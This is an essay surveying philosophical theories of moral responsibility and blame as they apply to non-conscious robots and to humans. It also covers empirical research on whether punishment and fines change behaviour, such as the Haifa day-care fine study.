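# How non-conscious robots and conscious humans should be held responsible

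## What is being compared, and what does holding responsible mean?

To hold an agent responsible is to respond to what it did with blame, praise, punishment, reward or a demand for amends. Philosophers disagree about what justifies such responses. One common answer is that their effects justify them, since blame and praise teach people how to act. This answer seems to apply to some robots too, because they also adjust what they do when people approve or disapprove, though they may feel nothing. In *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, the philosopher Atle Ottesen Søvik (2022) concludes that people can hold humans and robots responsible with the same goal of influencing their behaviour, but should do it in different ways because humans are conscious and robots, he assumes, are not.

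The claim that robots and humans should be held responsible in different ways is the less disputed part of Søvik's view. Philosophers who reject robot responsibility altogether insist on the difference between humans and machines even more strongly than he does. Few dispute the facts he starts from, that feedback can change what a learning machine does and that blame does something useful among people. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) report broad agreement among theorists that blame has valuable functions.

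The common goal is disputed. Some philosophers hold that wrongdoers deserve blame whether or not it changes anything, and that influence therefore cannot be what justifies blame. Others doubt that anything people do to a machine could count as holding it responsible. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents that can bear responsibility, and that some critics argue nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.

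Søvik himself leaves some room for this second doubt. He thinks it unobjectionable to "punish" a robot to change its behaviour, even if the robot has little capacity for responsible conduct, because this is only part of its training. He suggests that "correcting" would be a better word. On his view, then, correcting a robot does not yet amount to treating it as morally responsible. For that, the robot would also have to be intelligent enough to tell right from wrong in most of the new situations it meets.

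### Causing harm, being blameworthy, being blamed

People sometimes blame the weather for a road closure. Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, set this use of the word aside because the blame that matters morally presupposes a responsible agent whom others may properly call to account. A robot that injures a pedestrian has caused harm, as a storm can, but that alone does not make it blameworthy. An agent can also be open to blame for a harm it did not cause, as a bystander is if he makes no attempt to save a drowning child. Søvik borrows from the philosopher Hilary Bok the idea that people who hold someone responsible compare what he did with what he should have done.

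Brink and Nelkin define being blameworthy as being a fitting target of blame. They hold that a person is blameworthy when she had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong and failed to take it. Such an opportunity requires some competence with moral norms and some control over the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a looser list of conditions that most analyses share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act without compulsion. A robot can clearly meet the causal condition, and the arguments about robots are mostly about what it would take to meet the other two.

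Whether anyone should blame a blameworthy person is a separate question. Brink and Nelkin point out that blame may be counterproductive, or hypocritical if the blamer has the same fault, but the target is still blameworthy in both cases. Conversely, Altehenger and Menges think it could make sense to blame AI systems even if no AI system can be blameworthy. They defend only a *pro tanto* reason for doing so, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh.

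This last position may not be coherent, depending on what blame is. Brink and Nelkin hold that the core of blame is an aversive attitude towards someone, based on the belief that he is blameworthy. If they are right, an engineer who is convinced that her robot is not blameworthy cannot sincerely blame it, though she can scold it or retrain it. Altehenger and Menges use a less demanding definition, on which blame is roughly a reaction to something about an agent or its behaviour that is bad by some norm. Both open anger and calmly unfriending someone online count. By this definition, the engineer's scolding may well be blame.

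Many accounts of blame centre on what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, which are emotional responses, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, to the good or ill will a person perceives in someone's conduct. Brink and Nelkin doubt that blame always involves these attitudes, since a parent seems able to blame a child she cares for without resenting the child. Holding someone responsible is also broader than blaming them. For example, a court that orders a defendant to pay compensation holds the defendant responsible even if nobody feels indignant.

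### Effects and desert

Søvik divides theories of responsibility into two groups. Forward-looking theories, which he calls consequentialist, justify holding people responsible by its effects on their later conduct and character. Basic-desert theorists say that a person who meets the conditions for responsibility deserves blame or praise simply for having done the act. The desert is "basic" because it does not depend on any further benefit, such as deterrence.

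Defenders of basic desert say that a practice aimed at good consequences should not be called responsibility. Their opponents reply that nobody can give a coherent account of how humans could be responsible in the basic-desert sense. On Søvik's reading, Derk Pereboom thinks that basic desert is the right understanding of responsibility but that it cannot be defended, and so he denies that humans are responsible for their actions at all. Søvik rejects basic desert and adopts Manuel Vargas's forward-looking theory, on which holding others responsible is a general strategy for cultivating good behaviour in them.

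The choice between these theories matters a great deal for robots. Suppose a delivery robot knocks someone over. A forward-looking theorist would ask whether a given response would make such accidents rarer. A desert theorist would ask whether the robot deserves blame, and evidence that scolding made it more careful would be irrelevant to that question.

Forward-looking theorists can distinguish holding an agent responsible from other useful ways of influencing it. On Søvik's account, an agent has the capacity for responsibility only if praise and blame can change how it acts through a normal process of reasoning. He says humans who lack this capacity are not proper targets of punishment, though others may confine them for safety, by the same reasoning that justifies quarantine. The condition also separates a robot that weighs people's disapproval when choosing what to do from one whose behavior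 an engineer changes by reprogramming it.

### Two senses of "conscious"

Søvik has in mind a difference in phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be in it. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) contrasts this with what Ned Block calls access consciousness. A state is access conscious if its content is available for use elsewhere in the mind, for instance in memory, reasoning or report. Pain in a burnt hand normally involves both, because it hurts and the person can remember it, mention it and plan around it.

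Philosophers distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness by imagining a zombie, a creature that functions exactly like a human being but has no experience. It would scream and snatch its hand from a hot stove without feeling anything. A robot that used signals from a damage sensor in its planning and fault reports would also respond to damage without feeling anything, however crude it was in other respects. Semler thinks access consciousness is plainly necessary for moral agency, so she disagrees with other philosophers only about phenomenal consciousness. From here on, "conscious" means phenomenally conscious unless otherwise specified.

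Søvik adds that phenomenal consciousness is non-physical. The definition does not require this, and someone who thinks experience is a physical process can still ask how people should treat a robot that lacks it. Søvik explicitly assumes that robots lack phenomenal consciousness, but allows that they may become conscious one day. Altehenger and Menges find the assumption plausible for present and near-future systems, while some philosophers doubt that it will hold for very advanced ones.

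### What counts as a robot

Søvik uses "robot" and "artificial agent" interchangeably, and a body is not essential. What matters is agency of a modest sort. Altehenger and Menges take their test for it from the philosopher Christian List, who set it out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An entity is a minimal agent if it has

- states that represent how things are, which do the work of beliefs;
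- states that motivate it, which do the work of desires or goals;
- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those representations.

A driverless car seems to pass the test, because it keeps a model of the road and uses it to steer towards a destination. A program that trades shares might also pass, even though it has no body. Altehenger and Menges assume that many existing systems pass, but they add that this gives the systems minds only in a minimal sense, which does not imply emotion, self-consciousness or experience.

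List's test has to set a low bar, because it identifies which things could be held responsible, not whether they are responsible. Toddlers and many nonhuman animals pass it. A two-year-old who wants a biscuit, sees where the tin is and climbs on a chair to reach it has all three marks, but it is at least an open question whether she is blameworthy for taking one. Semler's explanation is that toddlers can act but do not yet have moral concepts such as wrongness. Brink and Nelkin say it might be unfair to blame a small child for failing to break up a fight between her siblings.

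When parents correct toddlers and owners train dogs, responding to bad behaviour does good even though blameworthiness is doubtful or absent. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have used dogs as a model for machines for this reason. A dog can be the source of a morally significant act, such as rescuing someone or wrecking a neighbour's property, and its owner can correct it, but few people would call it morally responsible.

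### Standardists and functionalists

If minimal agency is not enough for moral agency, something more is required, and *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) describes two views of what that is. Standardists require certain inner states, usually including rationality, free will and phenomenal consciousness. Functionalists require only the right behaviour and reactions, which standardists would regard as mere signs of those states.

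Deborah Johnson is the main standardist in their survey. She holds that a moral agent must have its own desires, beliefs and other intentional states (states that are about something). Together, these states must make up a reason to act, and they must directly cause what the agent's body does. She denies that computers have such states. Floridi and Sanders, who are functionalists, require an entity to interact with its environment, to be able to change itself without an immediate outside prompt, and to be able to revise how it changes itself in light of results. They argue, in part, that nobody has direct access to another's mental states and that people already ascribe moral agency to one another based on what they can observe. They conclude that moral agency requires only observable features.

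That conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. One could equally keep the standardist concept and treat any machine that behaves like a moral agent *as if* it had the required states, a proposal Behdadi and Munthe attribute to Linda Johansson. The functionalist position also supports less responsibility for robots than it may appear to. Floridi and Sanders call artificial agents moral agents and possible sources of evil, but they do not think it right to blame them. They call such agents accountable, meaning that people may modify or delete them, but not responsible.

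Johnson's conditions sound much like List's. Both mention beliefs, desires and actions that result from them, yet she excludes computers and he does not, because they read "belief" and "desire" differently. Behdadi and Munthe argue that the capacities involved in practical rationality are dispositions to respond to circumstances in certain ways, and that a machine could have these without any conscious experience. They suspect that many participants in the debate are using different concepts of moral agency and disagree less than they suppose. They advise dropping the question of what a moral agent is and asking how far, and in what way, people should include machines in practices such as blame. Søvik's conclusion that robots and humans should be held responsible in different ways answers that practical question, although he reaches it by asking what a moral agent is.

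He counts himself a standardist because he thinks a robot's inner processes determine whether it is a moral agent. Unusually for a standardist, he also allows robots a large degree of responsibility. In his view, the processes that matter are representing alternatives, weighing goals, storing the results of past choices and letting those results shape later ones. These are causal processes that can run without conscious experience. On his account, responsibility comes in degrees for both humans and robots, and it grows as an agent's own history shapes its choices more.

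Søvik combines this with event-causal libertarianism, a theory of free will on which choices are ordinary causal processes but are free only if the future is not already fixed. The claim about a common goal does not depend on libertarianism. Søvik takes the theory of responsibility from Vargas, who combines it with compatibilism, the view that free will is possible even if everything that happens was determined in advance.

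Semler reaches a similar conclusion using stricter criteria. She argues that an entity without consciousness could act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why an act is wrong, and could therefore be morally responsible. She claims only that this is conceptually possible, and grants that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness. Søvik concedes that a non-conscious robot would lack understanding in the full sense, because its internal signals would not be *about* anything for it, so he speaks of a non-conscious version of responsibility alongside the conscious one. Semler goes further and thinks that knowing what pain does to people and why it counts against an act is sufficient understanding. She still accepts that some kinds of praise would be inappropriate for such an agent, such as praise meant to make it happy.

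## Can blaming and praising people be justified by its effect on what they do later?

### Blame as a cause of better conduct

*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) lists Hobbes, Hume, Adam Smith and Mill among the earlier philosophers who acknowledged that blame regulates behaviour. In the twentieth century, several philosophers made this effect the whole justification of blame, largely to settle an argument about free will. If determinism is true, everything that happens was fixed in advance, so a thief could have done nothing except steal, and it seems unfair to blame him. These philosophers replied that blame makes sense because choices have causes, and blame can be one of them.

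Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle (a group of philosophers hostile to traditional metaphysics), thought that free will was a false problem. *Free Will* (Bonicalzi, 2024) explains that he traced it to confusion about words such as "freedom" and "will", and expected it to disappear once philosophers clarified them. In "When is a Man Responsible?", a chapter of his *Problems of Ethics*, Schlick argues that punishment exists to give people motives for acting differently, so the responsible person is the one in whom a new motive would have prevented the act and could prevent its repetition. If a robber forces a cashier at gunpoint to open the safe, the robber's motives are the ones that need changing.

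Patrick Nowell-Smith argued similarly in the journal *Mind* in 1948 that people should praise and blame only the kinds of action that praise and blame can alter. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, treats him as a typical "optimist", meaning someone who thinks blame would still be justified if determinism were true. Optimists say that compulsion, insanity, ignorance and accident excuse people because blame does not generally prevent acts that come about in those ways. This explanation is attractive because it needs no metaphysics, but it does not fit ordinary practice perfectly. Punishing people for honest accidents might well make everyone more careful, but most people would still think it unfair.

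In the best-known example, Smart (1961, *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*) compares two schoolboys. Tommy is so stupid that threats, promises and punishments make no difference to whether he neglects his homework. The other boy is lazy, but a schoolmaster's threats can get him to work. It is therefore worth holding the lazy boy responsible but not Tommy, even if determinism is true, because the threats help determine what the lazy boy does. Jefferson (2019, *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*) takes Smart to mean that a responsible agent is simply one whom praise and blame can influence.

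People also praise things that praise can't change, such as a singer's natural voice. Smart deals with this by separating two senses of "praise". In one, praising something means grading it highly, and the opposite is "dispraise". In the other, the opposite is blame, and praising someone implies that she was responsible for what she did. A teacher who gives Tommy's homework a low mark dispraises it without blaming Tommy. Smart was happy for people to grade one another's characters as they grade talents or looks, but he wanted them to give up whatever in blame depends on believing that the wrongdoer had a free will outside the chain of causes. People can grade machines too, since a reviewer can call a robot's driving poor without taking a view on whether the robot is responsible for it.

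### Dennett on deterrence

Daniel Dennett reaches a similar position by thinking about criminal law. According to Gogoshin, he starts by asking what punishment is for, because punishment is the most explicit way people hold one another responsible. He argues that most people are rational enough to avoid acts that would lose them their liberty or good name, but that more of them would do wrong without a system of threats. The threats deter most people, and those who behave well get the benefits of living among others who cooperate. Dennett calls this "the best game in town" for reducing wrongdoing without spending too much on enforcement.

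The argument gives a reason to punish some people whom punishment will not improve. Smart's schoolmaster threatens the lazy boy to change him, but a court that relies on deterrence may punish a thief who will certainly steal again, because other people soon stop fearing a threat that courts never carry out.

Dennett also responds to the objection that nobody creates his own character. He thinks it is neither possible nor necessary to work out how far a person made himself what he is. People hold one another responsible anyway, within limits they do not examine very closely, and this leads to more responsible behaviour. He adds that people who take responsibility even for their accidents tend to gain control and have fewer of them. All this may be true, but a prisoner could still ask why he in particular should be punished to encourage good conduct in everyone else, and the size of the benefit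 to others does not show that the arrangement is fair to him.

Smart's test also raises difficulties about who counts as responsible. A dog that stops chewing shoes after a scolding has responded to something very like blame, so it seems to pass. Jefferson points out that if responsibility increased with susceptibility to influence, children would be more responsible than adults. Praise and blame can influence both the lazy boy and the dog, so we need some other way to distinguish them.

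### Strawson's objection

Strawson thought the optimists had left out something more basic. He wrote that the usefulness of blame in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it.

Strawson begins with how much people care about one another's intentions. If a man treads on a woman's hand, it may hurt just as much if he was trying to help her as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt and is unlikely to resent the accident. Likewise, she will be grateful to someone who meant to do her a favour, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit her. These responses rest on a demand that other people show her a reasonable degree of goodwill. Indignation expresses the same demand on behalf of someone else, and a person who feels guilt applies it to himself. He thinks these three kinds of response belong together, and that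 a person who had one without any trace of the others would hardly be recognisable as an ordinary human being.

Strawson therefore explains excuses differently from Nowell-Smith. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that an injury did not come from ill will, so the injured person stops resenting the man for it but still treats him as a responsible agent. Someone who says that he is only a child, or that he is deranged, is asking her to stop making the usual demands of him. People who accept such a plea tend to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which they see someone as a person to manage, cure or train. They may still fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways, but they cannot resent or forgive him. They may fight or negotiate with him, but they can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

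Anyone can for a while see a normal adult as someone to be managed, perhaps to get some relief from a difficult relationship, but Strawson doubts that human beings could do it all the time. He objects that the optimists describe all blame in the language of policy, treatment and control, as if the blamer were seeing the other person this way. If a woman told a friend who had let her down that she was angry because anger would make him more reliable, he could fairly answer that she was training him and was not really angry with him. Another worry is political, because if everyone is to be managed, only the people in charge could act on the optimists' advice.

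Strawson accepts that blame regulates behaviour, and says that people may have good reason to drop or change a practice that turns out not to work. He even says that the optimist's view, which justifies blame by its effects, is correct if modified radically enough. But he denies that people adopted resentment and gratitude as tools for regulating behaviour. Human practices of blame, he writes, "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them", and he thinks we cannot understand how they influence people without remembering this. That seems right, since a reproach stings largely because the person who receives it believes that the other person means it.

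He also claims that the whole framework of reactive attitudes neither needs nor permits an outside justification, but this is more doubtful. He compares the framework to the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which people can refine but cannot give up. Yet he also says that if people could choose whether to keep these attitudes, the rational way would be to weigh the gains and losses to human life. That sounds like a forward-looking test, and McGeer (2014) reads him as "avowedly consequentialist". Jefferson draws on this reading but calls it controversial, since others take Strawson's main point to be that nobody can escape the attitudes.

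### Justifying the practice instead of each act

Later forward-looking theorists have tried to keep what Smart got right while answering Strawson. In *Building Better Beings*, Vargas (2013) does this by changing both the aim of blame and what its effects are supposed to justify.

The new aim of blame and praise is to make people better agents, meaning better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them. A man who shouts at his children and stops only when the neighbours can hear has improved his behaviour out of fear, but he has not become the kind of agent Vargas has in mind. He would have to see that he frightens the children, and stop because of it. This also explains why the dog is a poor example of responsibility, since, as Jefferson says, nobody expects a dog to understand why it should not have chewed the shoes.

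On this theory, which *Précis of Building Better Beings* (2015) calls the "agency cultivation model", the effects of blame and praise justify a system of practices, so a single act of blame need not do any good. The system is justified if people who resent, thank, accuse and forgive one another as they now do become more responsive to moral considerations than they would under other arrangements. Vargas grants that his indignation may sometimes fail to influence anyone. He thinks it can still have a proper place, because the system would not work without many people who are disposed to feel indignant.

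The reason for having an offside rule in football is that it makes for a better game, but a referee deciding whether a player was offside should consider where the player was standing, not the quality of the game. On this view, people who blame someone should likewise look back at what the person did and why, and the benefits of blame only explain why people should have the practice. Jefferson gives the benefits a somewhat larger role. She agrees that people must look back to evaluate the act, but thinks they should look forward when they decide what reaction is appropriate.

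The distinction between practice and act answers much of Strawson's complaint. A woman who resents a betrayal need not be thinking about anybody's moral education, and may do more good if she isn't. Jefferson compares this with Peter Railton's argument that a person can sometimes produce better results by not constantly aiming at them. She admits that only evidence can show whether the same is true of blame. She also expects some of Strawson's followers to reply that the theory still appeals to the wrong kind of reason, though indirectly. They have a point, because nobody chose resentment the way people chose the offside rule. Vargas's theory is probably more useful for deciding which ways of blaming to keep or change than for explaining why people blame at all.

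Not everyone who likes Smart's theory accepts this repair. *Get Smart* (2021) defends an act-consequentialist justification, which judges each instance of blame by its own outcome. It also keeps something close to Smart's account of a responsible agent as one whom others can influence.

### McGeer on moral sensitivity as a skill

Victoria McGeer has a theory of how other people's reactions could produce the sensitivity that Vargas wants. In a passage that Gogoshin quotes, she calls this sensitivity "an essentially social skill, requiring social feedback to develop and maintain". People are disposed to correct one another and to learn from being corrected. When a girl tells her brother's secret and he is furious, his anger shows her that the secret mattered and that she should have thought about him. After enough episodes like this, she begins to weigh such things without anyone getting angry.

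McGeer and Philip Pettit argue that the reactions can be imagined. According to Jefferson, they think people become more responsive to reasons partly because they know others will judge what they do and may ask them to justify it. A manager tempted to blame a junior colleague for his own mistake may imagine trying to justify this to her, realize that he couldn't, and admit his mistake.

McGeer argues that people need continuing feedback from others to maintain their moral sensitivity, much as they lose a foreign language when they have no one to speak it with. If she is right, powerful people whom nobody dares to criticise should become less sensitive to moral reasons, even if they were well brought up. People who are criticised can also argue back, and McGeer thinks that people discover and renegotiate their norms through such exchanges as circumstances change. A fine or an electric shock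 may stop someone from doing something, but it does not by itself show him what was wrong with it or give him a chance to disagree.

Vargas has one theory of why the practice of blame is worth having and a separate theory of which capacities make someone a responsible agent. McGeer worries about a "justificatory gap" between the two, because the practice might work best overall if people also held some individuals responsible who, by Vargas's own account, are not responsible agents.

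Jefferson tries to combine the two theories. She defines a responsible agent as someone whose moral agency can develop or continue through being held responsible. It follows that a person who could never learn from blame is not morally responsible, however cruel he is. She accepts this for psychopaths if they cannot grasp moral demands, which she regards as an open question. Others may still call such a person callous and threaten him with sanctions, but they should not expect him to see that he was wrong. Vargas's separate theory avoids this result, which many people will consider an advantage.

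Children fit Jefferson's theory better. She thinks it more accurate to say that children are partly responsible, and that parents hold them partly responsible, than to say, as many people would, that children are not responsible but should be held responsible so that they learn. If a one-year-old hits someone, the parent takes his hand away and says "no". If an older child kicks a playmate, the parent gives her an explanation, asks how she would feel, and perhaps bans computer games that evening. Strawson had noticed the same progression and described it as a rehearsal between parents and children that gradually becomes real.

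### Influence, failure and the dead

Søvik sets out four common objections to the forward-looking view and Vargas's replies. One objection is that influencing people and holding them responsible are different things. Vargas replies, in line with the condition Søvik adopts, that the influence must work through a person's deliberation and make him want to behave differently. This rules out a doctor who sedates a violent patient, but not a blackmailer, who also works on his victim's deliberation, or an advertiser, who makes people want things. The reply succeeds only when combined with the rest of Vargas's theory, on which the influence should make people more responsive to *moral* considerations. Smart could not have made the same reply, because he cared only about whether the lazy boy did his homework.

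Another objection is that blame often fails. Vargas agrees, but replies that it often works as a general strategy. A practice can be worth having even if it fails in many cases, as vaccination is, but blame needs more than frequent success to be justified. Jefferson more plausibly requires the practice to make people more moral than the alternatives would. She accepts that if people's present ways of blaming fall short of this, they should abandon them where they can, and she cites Hanna Pickard's work on how irrational and unhelpful blame can be. The forward-looking view therefore depends on facts about human psychology in a way that a belief in basic desert does not. That need not count against it, but nobody can defend ordinary blame on forward-looking grounds without evidence.

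A further objection is that people blame the dead, whom no one can improve. Vargas answers that people often blame without intending to improve anyone, that the practice has this effect anyway, and that blame for the dead can influence the living. Jefferson adds that people who care about their reputations after death have a reason to behave well now. This influence is a good explanation of why people might want to keep the custom, but it is less relevant to whether the blame is accurate. A historian who blames a long-dead general for a massacre means that he was guilty of it, and she would have to withdraw the charge if he turned out to have been elsewhere, even if it was doing her readers good.

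Vargas can say that the general had the capacities of a responsible agent when he gave the order, and that the norms of a justified practice count such an order as blameworthy. Jefferson ties responsibility to the possibility of influence, which limits what she can say. She concludes that the general *was* blameworthy and that it is a mistake to say he still is. This sounds odd, but perhaps it matters little, since she agrees that people can truly say he acted badly and was responsible at the time.

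### Framing the innocent

The most serious objection is that this justification seems to allow punishing innocent people. Suppose a string of arson attacks has frightened a town, the police have no suspect, and a conviction would deter others from starting fires. If the purpose of punishment is to improve conduct, it is hard to see why the police should not frame a vagrant. In Søvik's summary, Vargas replies that the best general strategy is to influence the people who caused the harm.

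This clearly answers one version of the objection. If a government openly punished people regardless of what they had done, the threat of punishment would give nobody a reason to obey the law, because a law-abiding citizen would be in as much danger as an arsonist.

The police in the example, however, will tell the public that the vagrant did it, and people will be deterred because they believe he did. A policy of punishing the guilty, with an occasional secret exception when the stakes are high, might deter people at least as well as a policy without exceptions. Vargas could answer that such secrets get out, and that officials with permission to frame people would soon abuse it. Both are likely, but then the vagrant's protection depends on how well the police can keep a secret, which seems wrong. His complaint is that he did not commit the crime, and he would have the same complaint even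 if the deception were perfect.

Vargas's aim of cultivating moral agency helps somewhat more than deterrence does. Punishment cannot teach the vagrant that he should not have started the fires, because he did not start them. But the townspeople may come away with a stronger sense that arson is wrong. Vargas relies on such effects on bystanders to explain why people blame the dead. If he counts the benefit to the living of condemning a dead general, he needs some further reason not to count the benefit to the town of condemning an innocent vagrant.

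The phrase "causally responsible" is also a poor guide to who is innocent. A man who is pushed into a shop window helps cause the damage but is not to blame for it. Søvik's bystander is to blame for a drowning that he did not cause. To pick out the right people, Vargas would have to rely on his account of responsible agency and on the norms of the practice. McGeer's gap would then reappear as the question of why people should follow those norms in a particular case where breaking them would do more good.

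Søvik adds that Vargas could have given other ethical reasons for not punishing the innocent. This brief remark is the better answer, and Jefferson shows how to develop it. She discusses a related case, in which others would benefit if people blamed someone who is not a responsible agent at all. She argues that explaining responsibility by its consequences does not commit anyone to judging everything that way. A forward-looking theorist can believe in rights, and can hold that no benefit to others outweighs a person's right not to be blamed when he is not blameworthy. She also doubts that others would benefit. When a severely autistic teenager who cannot speak attacks his family under stress, someone may have to restrain him, but treating him as fully blameworthy would only teach onlookers to lack compassion and to misunderstand what moral agency requires. This second argument, as she says,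 depends on the facts, while her appeal to rights does not.

On this answer, the effects of blame on later conduct explain why people should have the practice, but whom they may blame depends on fairness. Vargas's reply tried to derive both from the effects, and it does not succeed. Defenders of basic desert will say this shows that guilt matters apart from any benefit, and they are partly right. A forward-looking theorist who accepts the limit agrees that people must not blame the innocent, but she need not agree that guilt is itself a reason to make anyone suffer. Unlike a believer in basic desert, she can say that there is no point in blaming a guilty person if it would do no good to anybody, now or later, directly or through the practice.

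### Reasons or sanctions

These theories set very different conditions for holding anything other than a person responsible. Gogoshin describes the consequentialists, from Schlick to Dennett, as requiring only that the agent be able to regulate its behaviour in response to sanctions and rewards. Vargas, McGeer and Jefferson require that it be able to respond to moral reasons. Dogs and very small children can meet the lower standard without meeting the higher one.

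Responding to sanctions and responding to reasons are easy to confuse in practice, because both often lead to the same behaviour. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras is responding to a sanction. People still hold him responsible, because he is capable of seeing that he might kill someone and of slowing down for that reason. Responsibility therefore depends on what an agent is able to respond to, which its behaviour on a single occasion may not reveal.

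The same uncertainty would arise about a delivery robot that slows down outside schools after its operators penalised it for speeding there. It may have learned only to avoid the penalty, and so may still drive fast past a playground where it has never been penalised. Or it may slow down at the playground too, because it represents that children may run into the road and gives weight to the harm a collision would do them. The robot would qualify by Smart's standard in both cases, since the penalty changed its behaviour. By Vargas's standard, it would not qualify in the first case, and would qualify in the second only if giving weight to harm in this way amounts to responding to a moral reason.

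## How well do blame and praise change what people do?

Forward-looking theorists justify blame by its effects on conduct, so their case depends on what those effects are. Suppose a nurse keeps arriving late for her shift, and the colleague who has to stay until she comes complains. She may become punctual because she is afraid of losing her job, because she hates having a colleague annoyed with her, or because she realises that he has been missing his children's bedtime and decides that this is unfair to him. Smart would have been content with any of these reasons. Vargas and McGeer need people to change for the last reason fairly often, because they think blame makes people more responsive to moral considerations.

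Much of the research is about the fear of sanctions, and much of it comes from courts and laboratory games. It is weaker evidence about blame in families, friendships and workplaces, where people do most of their blaming.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists distinguish the certainty of a punishment, meaning the chance that an offender will receive it, from its severity. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian legal reformer, argued in 1764 that certainty does more to prevent crime. The criminologist Daniel Nagin makes a narrower version of this claim in *Deterrence*, a chapter that builds on his 2013 review of the research. He thinks the main deterrent is the chance of being caught by the police, and that the sentence that follows matters much less.

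Early studies compared crime rates and punishments across American states. They could not show whether punishment deters crime, because high crime may change how courts punish, and because prison prevents some crime just by keeping offenders locked up. Nagin relies on five later studies that better avoid these problems.

Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. The two groups were similar in age, race and time already served. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among those who faced a third strike. The law deterred crime if the groups were otherwise alike, but nobody can be sure of that without random assignment. Even so, Helland and Tabarrok thought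 the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

Three of the other studies found no effect. Lee and McCrary could not detect a drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when the adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. Using a national survey of young Americans, Hjalmarsson found that young men put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car about five percentage points higher after reaching the age of majority, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect when federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, began seeking much longer sentences for gun crimes.

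In the fifth study, a randomised trial, Weisburd and colleagues tested ways of getting people to pay court fines. The threat of jail worked very well, even though the term would be short, because jail was imminent and almost certain. Paying a debt differs from giving up burglary, but Nagin thinks the five studies together show that making a short sentence somewhat longer deters people, while adding years to an already long one has little or no effect. The US Office of Justice Programs, in a summary of his 2013 review, suggests this is partly because people who commit crimes know little about the penalties for them.

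Nagin has another explanation that is more relevant to blame. Someone who is arrested can lose the good opinion of friends and family, and perhaps a job, whatever sentence follows. These losses may be far worse than the legal penalty. If so, some of the apparent fear of legal punishment is fear of what other people will think.

Being threatened with punishment and being punished also have different effects. Nagin and his co-authors concluded that prison, compared with community sentences, either makes no difference to later offending or slightly increases it. Similarly, if the lazy boy in Smart's example ignores the schoolmaster's threat, punishing him may not change his behavior, and the schoolmaster would have to justify the punishment by its effect on the rest of the class.

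More recent reviewers are cautious about how punishment affects crime. Van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero (2025), in *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, list 13 ways punishment might affect offending, five of which would reduce it and eight of which would increase it. The count does not show which effects are larger, and they found the evidence for many of them mixed and inconclusive. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory*, complain that after more than 250 years nobody has systematically answered when legal punishment deters. They discuss Lawrence Sherman's idea that people who regard an authority as illegitimate may respond to punishment with defiance and more crime.

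The results are better when the authorities focus on the people most likely to offend. In "focused deterrence" programmes, police warn particular groups that further violence will bring a swift response, while community members ask them to stop and social services offer help. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* reviews 50 controlled evaluations, in which crime fell by 23 per cent relative to comparison groups. Only nine of the evaluations used random assignment. Because the programmes combine a threat with a moral appeal and practical support, we can't tell from them how much effect the threat has by itself.

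### A fine that made parents later

In the research above, sanctions that fail usually just have no effect. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied a fine that backfired. They observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents were late a teacher had to wait with the children. After four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, less than a babysitter earned in an hour.

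These six centres each averaged about 8 late pick-ups a week before the fine and about 16 with it. The four centres without a fine had no noticeable change. The researchers removed the fine at the start of week 17, but late pick-ups stayed high, averaging nearly 19 a week per centre in the last four weeks.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer an explanation that has little to do with morality. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as excluding the child. They learned from the fine that the worst that could happen was a small charge. On this account, parents were responding to sanctions all along, and the fine replaced a vague, frightening sanction with a mild, certain one. The paper's title, "A Fine Is a Price", suggests another explanation, that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher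 and now felt they were buying a service. In that case, the fine removed a moral reason for punctuality that had been working fairly well.

The study covers only ten centres in one part of one city, after the researchers dropped two others whose records were incomplete. The fine was also very small, and the researchers expect a very large one would have stopped the lateness. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to separate the explanations. They paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who failed to do it left a partner with extra work. On average, people performed equally well whether failure cost them nothing, a small payment to the partner or a payment proportional to the extra work. But the payments made people who cared about others less likely to do the task, and more selfish people more likely to.

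The more considerate participants complied more when the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that it could not be seen as compensation. This supports the second explanation of the day-care result, but the finding depends on dividing participants by their social attitudes.

*Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) let people take money from another player, charging some of them a fee beforehand and others an equal fine afterwards. The fee reduced the total taken, but the fine had no significant overall effect. If penalties that backfire always did so because people treat them as prices, we would expect the fee to work less well than the fine.

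### Disapproval that costs nothing

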